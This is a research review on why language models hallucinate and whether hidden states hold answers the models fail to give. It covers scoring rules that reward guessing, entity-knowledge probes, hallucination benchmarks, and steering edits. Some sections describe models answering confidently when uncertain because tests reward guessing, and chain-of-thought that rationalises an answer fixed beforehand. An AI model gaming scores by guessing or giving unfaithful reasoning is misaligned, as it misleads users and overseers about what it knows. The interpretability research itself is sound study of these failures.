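The bound rests on a more general result. Kalai and colleagues take a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the model's output probabilities to separate the two. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting. The result also covers mistakes with other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counts letters reliably. The general result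 doesn't rule out that the model holds the correct answer internally, because it uses only output probabilities, and hidden states might sort the statements better. The result on arbitrary facts does rule this out for facts missing from the training text, because it holds for any learning method.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes an idealised setting in which the training text contains no falsehoods, there is one way to state each fact, and the questions resemble those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing these assumptions should only produce more errors.

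The assumption that facts are arbitrary has the opposite effect. In the theorem, each correct answer is random and independent of the others, but real facts usually come with clues to the answer. A model that had never read who makes the Volvo B58 could still make a good guess from the name. So the bound fits birthdays better than it fits most of the questions in the studies described so far.

The framework also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that a "fact" here is just a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

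Calibration is the most important condition. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and declines everything else. Both escape the bound because they are badly calibrated, as measured by $\delta$. Kalai and Vempala therefore say that hallucination is not inevitable. Their result applies to models that have only been through the main training run, and later training can reduce hallucinations while making calibration worse. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

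Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate facts that appear several times in the training data. Their example is the titles of articles and books, which appear in CVs, indexes and other people's references. Models were notorious for inventing titles, so something else must cause those errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity, but a failure to recall a stored title would also explain the errors.

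### Why guessing pays

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore ranks higher than an otherwise identical model that declines.

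They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60 percent sure can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering and 0 from declining, so it should decline. These are the expected scores at several levels of confidence:

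| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty of 3 ($t = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 |

Stating the threshold gives every model the same target. Without it, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses could each be following the best strategy for a different penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty added to mainstream tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence next to the many that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

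The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a model would do if its developer optimised it for these scores. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure how much the rule changes their guessing.

This half of the argument also doesn't depend on missing knowledge. A model that is 60 percent sure has some information about the answer, and may have stored the fact but recall it unreliably. Under the usual grading it should answer anyway, and it will be wrong 40 percent of the time. So even if every error were a guess, some guesses would be about facts the model holds.

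### Do models know the answers they get wrong?

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether a model already holds the correct answer when it makes false statements. They started from the idea of snowballing, in which a model gives a wrong answer early and then supports it with further false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately.

Researchers asked three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) 200 difficult questions from SimpleQA. In 111 responses, the model stated a wrong fact and added at least one claim that built on it. The researchers cut off each of these responses at the wrong fact, replaced it with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of responses with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent.

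The researchers also tried replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact. On the 97 items where the model continued in both cases, 60.8 percent of the continuations were free of errors after the new wrong fact and 54.6 percent after the correct one, a difference that is not statistically significant. The result with the correct fact is therefore not enough to show that it freed the model to use what it knew. If the models had known a lot about the correct answer, the correct fact should have helped more than another wrong one. Perhaps any change interrupts the original chain of elaboration.

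The comparison excludes the model's refusals to continue, 12 of which came after a wrong fact and 5 after the correct one. The model may have detected the falsehood in some of those 12, so excluding them could hide a small advantage for the correct fact.

When Sadi and colleagues asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. The researchers conclude that the first error comes from missing knowledge and not from a suppressed truth. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had selected questions the model had just got wrong and then asked nearly the same questions in different words. A model that stores the fact but can't recall it from a short question would fail both times.

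Calderon and colleagues' storage test could separate these cases from facts the model never learned. They found that Gemini 3 Pro stores nearly all the rare facts. That is compatible with this result, partly because ALLaM-2-7B, a small model, produced 72 of the 111 errors, and small models store far fewer facts.

The finding about rare facts doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's argument either, which concerns facts that appear at most once in the training text. Few facts from Wikipedia are likely to be that rare.

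Sadi and colleagues also compared two models trained on the same text: Pythia 2.8B, which uses attention, and Mamba 2.8B, which combines information from earlier tokens in another way. Each answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. This overlap would be expected if the training text, or the difficulty of the questions, determines what a model can answer. But both models answered so few questions correctly that the test could hardly have detected an effect of the architecture.

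### Registering a gap and answering anyway

A model that lacks a fact may still represent internally that it lacks it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, so researchers can add more of that direction and observe how the model's behavior changes.

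Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some of the models' internal features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown names was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and a film called "20 Angry Men", while a feature for known names was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". The features that distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories were mostly in the middle layers.

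To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed them during a run. Gemma 2 2B's chat version normally declines some questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature $d$ added to the hidden state $x$,

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

it declined nearly all of 100 such questions, and it also refused to answer about a well-known player. With the known-name feature added instead, it invented facts about Wilson Brown. On average, though, adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced them a lot.

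The push was strong, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, changing the feature changed the answer, which a probe score alone can't show. The researchers had also found the features in the base model, which suggests that later training taught the chat model to connect an existing signal to refusal.

The unknown-name feature also affects recall. It reduces how much the later layers attend to the name, which is where they normally retrieve facts about the subject. So if the feature were active by mistake for a subject the model has learned about, it could cause a recall failure. The researchers acknowledge that the definition of "unknown" allows for this, since a model can get every question about a name wrong and still have stored something about it.

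Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes declining to answer the default. Features that amount to "can't answer" are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it said that he plays chess.

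This can go wrong without any intervention when the model recognizes a name but can't supply the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write, because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. On this account, errors are most likely when the model recognizes a person's name but has stored few facts about them. But the Karpathy error doesn't show that a fact was missing, because the model may well have stored the titles of papers he did write.

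Ferrando and colleagues looked for a sign of uncertainty in questions that a model had chosen to answer. In Gemma 2B's chat version, they found a feature that is active between the question and the answer and tends to be stronger when the answer will be wrong. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. So the model often has an internal sign of uncertainty and answers anyway, but the sign is too unreliable to determine when the model should decline.

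### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026 the rates of leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4 percent each. Carbon's rate was 11 percent at launch, according to the Chinese business outlet Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

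A model with a hallucination rate of 59 percent can still answer most questions correctly, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it doesn't get right. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 percent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it launched the benchmark that the net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives no points for the rest. Fable therefore gives wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions, out of the 21 percent it doesn't get right, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57 percent.

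A low rate doesn't indicate knowledge either, because a model that declines to answer nearly every question will always do well on this measure. The third-lowest rate, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On an older version of the benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as lowest, with 1 percent.

The rate mostly reflects where a model sets its threshold for answering. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of its answer to 60 questions, 60 percent sure on 30 more, and has no idea about the last 10. Its confidence is accurate, and it can follow either of two rules:

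| Rule | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 72 | 18 | 10 | 64% | 54 |
| Answer if more than 75% sure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 13% | 48 |

The model's knowledge is the same in both rows, but its hallucination rate is about five times as high under the bolder rule. That rule also has the higher net score, because a 1-point penalty makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 50 percent, as in Kalai and colleagues' formula. A developer who wanted the best net score would therefore accept the higher hallucination rate.

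Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the correct answer, but the benchmark shows only that the model didn't give that answer. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model never learned the fact, stored it but failed to recall it, or learned a misconception from its training text. The gap between 4 and 59 percent is good evidence that leading models differ in how readily they answer when they are likely to be wrong. Finding out how much of the 59 percent is missing knowledge would require testing whether GPT-6.2 Astra can correctly answer the questions it got wrong when given a more helpful context.

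## What a problem's representation contains before the answer is written

The strongest version of the claim that models hold answers they don't give is that the correct answer is already in a single vector, the hidden state at the last token of the question. If so, a model that then writes something false has failed to use an answer it had. Gekhman and colleagues could not test this because their probe read the hidden state only after they had added a candidate answer to the input. Other groups have examined the hidden state when the model has seen only the question.

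A model that answers immediately computes the first token of its answer from its internal state at the end of the problem, so that token, right or wrong, must be recoverable from that state. If the model reasons in writing first, it only has to produce an opening word such as "First" at that point, and the state may contain little else.

### The answer, the chance of success and the difficulty

A hidden state can encode the difficulty of a problem, or the model's chance of solving it, without encoding the answer. Similarly, a person can tell that 47 × 83 is harder than 4 × 8, and that they would almost certainly get it right with pencil and paper, before working out that the answer is 3,901.

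Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, puzzles in which a chain of rules singles out one of several candidates. The model solved 98.7 percent of them by writing out its reasoning. But a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt identified the right candidate only 17.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing (18.0 percent). The researchers probed only the last layer at this position, so an earlier layer could still have contained the answer.

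The chance of success has an exact meaning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define it as the probability that the model, continuing from the question, ends with a correct answer:

$$V_0 = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{question})$$

Like Kadavath and colleagues, they estimate the model's chance of answering correctly by the share of several attempts that succeed. This share depends on everything the model does after reading the question, so a high value doesn't mean the model has already worked out the answer when it finishes reading.

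A wrong answer also does not mean that the value was low. Subhnil and colleagues examined wrong solutions that two Qwen3 models gave to hard mathematics problems. They found that the model could not have solved some of the problems from the start, that it would have solved others on another attempt, and that a single step had ruined some attempts. A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct gets the same label in all three cases.

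Difficulty is even further from the answer, because a problem can be about equally hard for every person and every model. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes to predict how hard people find problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. The correlation was only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with difficulty scores based on language models' attempts.

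*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared how hard the AMC problems are for humans with how often the model solves them. Probes could predict both before the model wrote anything, but they predicted difficulty for humans more accurately. When the researchers let OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS reason for longer, its success rate became steadily harder to predict. This may be because success then depends more on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

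### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer and marked the result. Their probe is a difference of averages like the one Armstrong and colleagues used, but it scores the question alone, without a candidate answer. The researchers calculated this direction from TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the same trivia questions, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. These are the lowest and highest AUCs among the six models:

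| Questions | Hidden-state direction | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models, so the question itself contains much of what predicts success there. But the direction transferred much better to birth years, cities and sums, which suggests that it measures something more general than which trivia topics are hard. What it measures is not necessarily specific to the model, since Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states predict success about as well.

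The trivia direction was close to useless on GSM8K. In a test where it classified 50 percent of cases correctly, a direction calculated from GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67 percent correctly. So the hidden states contain some information about success on word problems, but not along the direction that works for facts. The models solved only 11 to 44 percent of these problems. Llama 3.1 8B can solve 85 percent with written reasoning, so the models were probably answering without it, and the result may not apply to models that reason first.

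The score seems to reflect how confident a model is about the person in the question, and no one could read a birth year from it. Among the birth-year questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and one about the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. A question about A. A. Milne scored very high, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. Some models occasionally replied that they didn't know, and those questions had the lowest scores of all.

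### Code the model has not written yet

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran a similar test on programming. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of problems with automatic tests, and passed 40 percent on the first try. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the task description predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, which attempts would pass.

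Longer descriptions tend to go with harder tasks, and the number of tokens in the prompt predicts success on its own with an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed its effect from the hidden states. For each of the 2,560 numbers $h_j$ in a state, he fitted a straight line to the prompt length $n$ and kept only what the line didn't explain:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

A probe on what remained after controlling for prompt length still reached 0.842, so the probe was not mostly measuring length. More flexible models that used only length reached at most 0.657, so a nonlinear relationship with length is unlikely to explain the result either.

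The correction doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting difficulty. The tasks range from easy to hard, and a short description can pose a hard problem, so a probe that recognised hard types of task would keep nearly all its accuracy after the correction. Of the 266 tasks the model failed at first, it solved only 20 in up to four further tries, even though it saw the error messages. Most failures were therefore on tasks beyond its ability under these conditions. Di Cicco also cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have been predicting which tasks need a long program.

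None of this shows that the program exists in the hidden state. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence about specific programs, but its experiments put the finished code in the prompt. In one example, CodeLlama 7B gave a faulty program a higher probability than a correct one. Across four models, a direction in the hidden states separated correct from incorrect programs better than probability did. Like the probe for the Volvo B58, this direction identifies a correct solution that someone has supplied.

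### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Some studies do find an answer at the end of the question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families questions with two possible answers and asked them to reason step by step. A probe read the hidden state just before the reasoning began and predicted the answer the model would eventually give. Averaged over the models, the results were:

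| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 1 point | 0.996 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | none | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 9 points | 0.910 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 10 points | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the answer was determined before the models started writing. Their state at that point contained much less information about the answer on logical deduction, presumably because the models worked out more of it as they wrote.

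However, the probe predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Gemma 2 2B got about 23 percent of the anachronism questions wrong, and the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. For nearly all of those errors, the hidden state must therefore have indicated the wrong answer before the model wrote it. This is evidence against a hidden correct answer on these questions, at least along the probe's direction.

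The commitment can also be reversed. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of the anachronism answers it had got right. To test whether the direction affects the answer, they added it to the hidden states while the model was reasoning. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. One model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The researchers intervened at every token after the question, so the test shows that the direction matters during the reasoning, but not how much the answer depends on the state at the end of the question.

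Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for the decision to use an external tool. In some cases a probe could detect the decision before the model wrote any reasoning, and changing the hidden states reversed it in 7 to 79 percent of examples. But choosing an action is simpler than computing an answer, because it requires only recognising the type of request.

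Results are mixed for questions with more answer options. On four-option MMLU questions, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the model's eventual answer from the end of the prompt 26.6 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. The same probe easily found an artificial answer signal they had added, but the model's own signal might take another form. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) probed two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, slightly later, during their reasoning. On easy MMLU questions that mainly test recall, a probe could read the final answer long before it appeared in the text. On difficult science questions that need several steps, the answer became readable much later. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

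Readings taken during reasoning are harder to interpret because the model may be about to mention a candidate it will later reject. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6 percent of the time and the final answer only 22.1 percent. On MMLU, with Qwen3-8B and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be named. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe for the final answer gave the model's own choice 79.8 percent of the time and the correct option 11.5 percent, so it too was detecting what the model would say rather than a better answer the model held.

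### Intermediate values in arithmetic

Calculations allow a more precise test because each step has a known value. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. They trained a separate linear probe for each value, token position and layer, with no sum appearing in both the training and test problems. They gave the model three worked examples, and it then wrote out its steps.

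The table gives the accuracy of the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B, at any token of the question and then at any token of the output:

| Problem | Value | Steps needed | In the question | In the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

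Probes could fully decode values stated in the question and partly decode the result of a single sum, but they could barely decode anything that took two or more steps until the model wrote its reasoning. In a test of nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on a two-step problem, probes applied before the reasoning recovered the intermediate value in 29 to 67 percent of cases and the final answer in 18 to 26 percent. For five of the nine models, the probes' accuracy on the final answer was exactly 17.8 percent, which suggests that those probes were just predicting the most common digit.

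To test causation, Kudo and colleagues took two problems with the same structure but different numbers. They copied hidden states from one run into the other, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the model switched to the other problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying states from the most recent written steps often switched the answer, while copying states from the question had little effect. When the model wrote "B = 5", the value depended on the "B = 2 + 3" it had just written and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. In some other model families, the question had a weak influence on this step.

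The researchers kept the original written steps in place during these tests, so the model could still read "B = 5" in its own text, whatever they changed in the question's hidden states. The tests show that the model relies on its written steps when it has them, but they can't show that the question's hidden states contain nothing useful.

The question's representations contain more about the answer when the model has to answer directly. Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve the two-step problem without writing any steps, and it was right 77.8 percent of the time. A probe could decode the final answer from the question in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 17.9 percent when the model went on to write its steps. The figure rose to 80.7 percent once the model began writing "A =". So even if a probe can't find an answer before the written reasoning, the model may have been able to compute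 it there.

Kudo and colleagues also looked at problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong. They could often decode the correct value from the hidden states shortly before the model wrote a different one. In one case, the correct value of B was 4 and the model wrote 0. They give examples instead of a rate. In these examples, the correct value appeared after the model had started reasoning through the problem.

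### Turning the end of the question towards the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* seems to support the strong claim. In two models, one change to the hidden state at the end of the question led to the right answer more often than written reasoning did.

The study covers 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic and common-sense questions. The researchers first let the model reason in writing and saved the hidden state at every token. They then ran the same question with an instruction to give only the answer, replaced the last hidden state of the prompt with a saved one, and let the model continue. If it now answered correctly, they called the saved state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". For each question they averaged the recovering states ($c^+$) and the failed states ($c^-$) and combined them:

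$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

Finally, they turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along $d$, keeping its length the same.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, turned along the question's own $d$ | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, turned towards the failed average | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, turned along the task's average $d$ | 46% | 50% |

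The question's own direction produced the correct answer in 64 percent of the cases where Llama had failed both with and without written reasoning, and in 70 percent of such cases for Qwen.

Recovering states were more common early in the reasoning, so the researchers checked whether a probe could tell them from failed ones by position alone. They shuffled labels among states at the same position and, as a separate control, gave each position a fixed random label. The real probes had average AUCs of 0.84 and 0.80, which were 0.22 and 0.20 higher than those of probes trained on the fixed random labels. Recovering and failed states therefore differ in more than their position.

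But these controls don't show that the state at the end of the question contained the answer. Turning that state to point fully along $d$ replaces everything in it except its length, so the result can't show what the state contained before.

The direction also depends on the answer key. If the correct answer to a yes/no question is "yes", the saved states that make the model answer "yes" count as recovering and those that make it answer "no" count as failed, so $d$ points towards "yes". If the key were "no", the same procedure would sort the states the other way and probably make the model answer "no". Consistent with this, the failed average reduced Llama's accuracy on StrategyQA's yes/no questions to 5 percent, far below guessing, although answers the researchers couldn't read also count as wrong.

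Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9 to 86 percent. The answers are numbers, so a chance push towards one multiple-choice option can't explain the gain. However, the model wrote an average of 39 tokens, mostly short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71". The new state started a computation that the model then carried out in text. The saved states also came from reasoning that had already solved parts of the problem.

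To show that the question alone is enough, someone would have to find the direction without using the written reasoning or the answer key. The researchers trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt, and accuracy did not change.

### What is present for each kind of task

For a question about a single fact, the hidden state contains a useful but imperfect estimate of whether the model will answer correctly, with AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.9. If the model gives the correct answer immediately, the state before it also contains at least the start of that answer. When the model is about to answer wrongly, evidence from questions with fixed options mostly suggests that the state represents the wrong option it will choose. These studies don't establish whether the state before the wrong answer "Blur" also contains some trace of the correct answer, "Oasis".

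When a question links several facts, a model can work out some of the links while reading. Yang and colleagues, cited by Kudo and colleagues, found that a model asked for the mother of a song's singer first identifies the singer and then the mother. On StrategyQA, whose questions often need several facts, Llama answered 64 percent correctly without written reasoning and 75 percent with it. Some of these answers must therefore be available almost immediately. On harder questions, the answer usually becomes readable only during the reasoning.

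For calculations, the state contains the given numbers and the results of some single sums, but rarely the result of a calculation with several steps. This is consistent with Llama's performance on GSM8K, where it solves 9 percent of problems when it answers directly and 85 percent when it writes out the steps. A wrong answer to a problem with several steps therefore usually means that the model hadn't finished the calculation, not that it had the correct answer and failed to express it.

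For code, the evidence shows only that the probe can estimate how likely a program is to pass its tests. A developer could use that estimate to send hard tasks to a stronger model, but it doesn't indicate what the correct program would be.

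## Whether a readable answer can be turned into the answer given

When a model is about to write "Blur", its hidden state at the end of the question may contain some trace of the correct answer, "Oasis". If it does, strengthening that trace might make the model write "Oasis" instead. In a paper released in March 2026 and later revised, Ruscio and Thompson tested both possibilities on the same errors. They looked for the correct answer in the hidden states, then changed the final hidden state and checked what the model would write.

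Eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each answered 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and got 14 to 28 percent right. Most of the study concerns only the first token of the answer. A question counts as a failure if the correct first token doesn't have the highest logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit.

### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson describe each failure by its selection margin, the logit of the correct token $a$ minus the logit of its strongest rival $b$:

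$$M = z_a - z_b = \langle h, W_U[a] \rangle - \langle h, W_U[b] \rangle$$

If $M$ is above 0, the correct token wins. Here is an invented case with only two tokens, in which a hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands. The readout vectors are (1, 0) for Oasis and (0.6, 0.8) for Blur, and the final hidden state is (3, 4). The logits are then

$$z_{\text{Oasis}} = 3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 = 3, \qquad z_{\text{Blur}} = 3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$$

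The margin is −2, so softmax gives Oasis a probability of 12 percent and greedy decoding outputs "Blur". The margin alone doesn't show whether Oasis has too little support or Blur has too much, or whether anything earlier in the run indicated Oasis.

### What three readers found

Ruscio and Thompson look for the correct token before the readout by reading the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, in layers between 40 and 90 percent of the way through the model. They call a failure readable if the correct first token scores higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about someone's birthplace, these decoys are other people's birthplaces, so encoding only that the answer is a city isn't enough to make a failure readable.

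They used three readers:

- The logit lens sends an intermediate hidden state straight through the model's own readout.
- The tuned reader first translates the state into the form it would have at the last layer, then applies the readout. The researchers fitted the translation without using any answers.
- The trained probe scores how well a hidden state matches a candidate token. It learned to do this from the correct answers and decoys of other questions.

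As a control, they trained a copy of the probe on the same data but with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct. These are the lowest and highest results among the eight models:

| Reader | Share of failures that are readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three real readers | 9.8–16.0% |

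The control ranked the correct token above all eight decoys about one time in nine, as guessing would. The trained probe did so 14 to 21 percentage points more often in every model, so some failures do contain a trace of the correct answer. But the probe found no trace in about 70 percent of failures, and the readers often flagged different failures as readable. Of the failures that either the logit lens or the tuned reader flagged, both flagged only 36 to 59 percent.

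The standard for calling an answer readable is also low, because the decoys come from other questions and need not include the wrong answer the model gave. A model that held only the information that a writer was Spanish might rank Madrid above eight cities outside Spain without having retrieved the writer's birthplace.

The model seems to use the trace, which raises the correct token's final score, but not enough for the model to output it. In readable failures, Ruscio and Thompson removed the correct token's direction from the hidden state at the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. They treat this result as provisional because they had matched records by question text, and some questions occur twice. They repeated the study without this problem on five newer Qwen3 models,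 and the margin fell by 1.6 to 3.8 logits relative to the control.

### Raising the correct token

Ruscio and Thompson then asked whether the correct token would win if it had as much support as correct tokens usually have. They measured support by how far the final hidden state points along the token's readout vector. If $u_a$ is that vector scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h + \big(T - \langle h, u_a \rangle\big)\, u_a$$

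where $T$ is the median support for the correct token on questions the model answers correctly. In the invented case, a target of 10 turns (3, 4) into (10, 4). Oasis rises from 3 to 10. Blur also rises, from 5 to 9.2, because the two readout vectors partly point the same way. The margin is now +0.8, and the model writes "Oasis".

The table compares this edit with four others:

| Change to the final hidden state | Failures in which the correct first token now wins |
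|---|---|
| Set the correct token to its usual support | 83.0–92.2% |
| Set the strongest rival to a rival's usual support | 2.6–7.6% |
| Both | 85.6–96.7% |
| Random change of the same size as the first edit | 0.0–0.6% |
| Remove the direction associated with common tokens | 1.7–5.4% |

The last row shows a test of whether models give wrong answers because those tokens are common. Common tokens tend to get higher logits whatever the question is, so a frequent wrong name starts with an advantage. In 67 to 82 percent of failures, the hidden state averaged over all the questions already favoured the wrong token over the correct one. But removing the direction associated with frequency rarely produced the correct token, so taking away the wrong token's advantage isn't usually enough when the correct token lacks support.

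Smaller models were harder to repair. In the Qwen3 family, the first edit repaired 47 percent of failures in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 85 percent in the model with 14 billion.

These results replace very different ones from the first version of the paper, which applied the model's final rescaling step twice and so distorted every measurement at the readout. Scores reconstructed that way gave the same top token as the model in 16 to 88 percent of cases, compared with 96 to 100 percent after the correction. The first version reported that the edit almost never worked on Qwen2.5-3B, and it divided models into two types based on such results. The revised version, which also uses different prompts, reports that the edit works on 91 percent of that model's failures, and it withdraws the division.

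We can infer little from the high success rate about whether the models already held the correct answer, because choosing the direction of the edit requires knowing that the band is Oasis. The algebra is the same for any token, so raising support for "Suede" far enough would make the model write "Suede". The random control doesn't address this, since a random direction doesn't favour any particular name. Ruscio and Thompson likewise present the edit only as evidence that enough support at the readout will select a token, not as a method for correcting answers or as evidence of what caused the error.

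### Readable failures are no easier to recover

Readable failures were not the easiest to repair, as they should have been if a readable answer were one the model had almost given. The edit recovered the first token in 74 to 90 percent of readable failures, depending on the model and the reader, compared with 83 to 92 percent of all failures.

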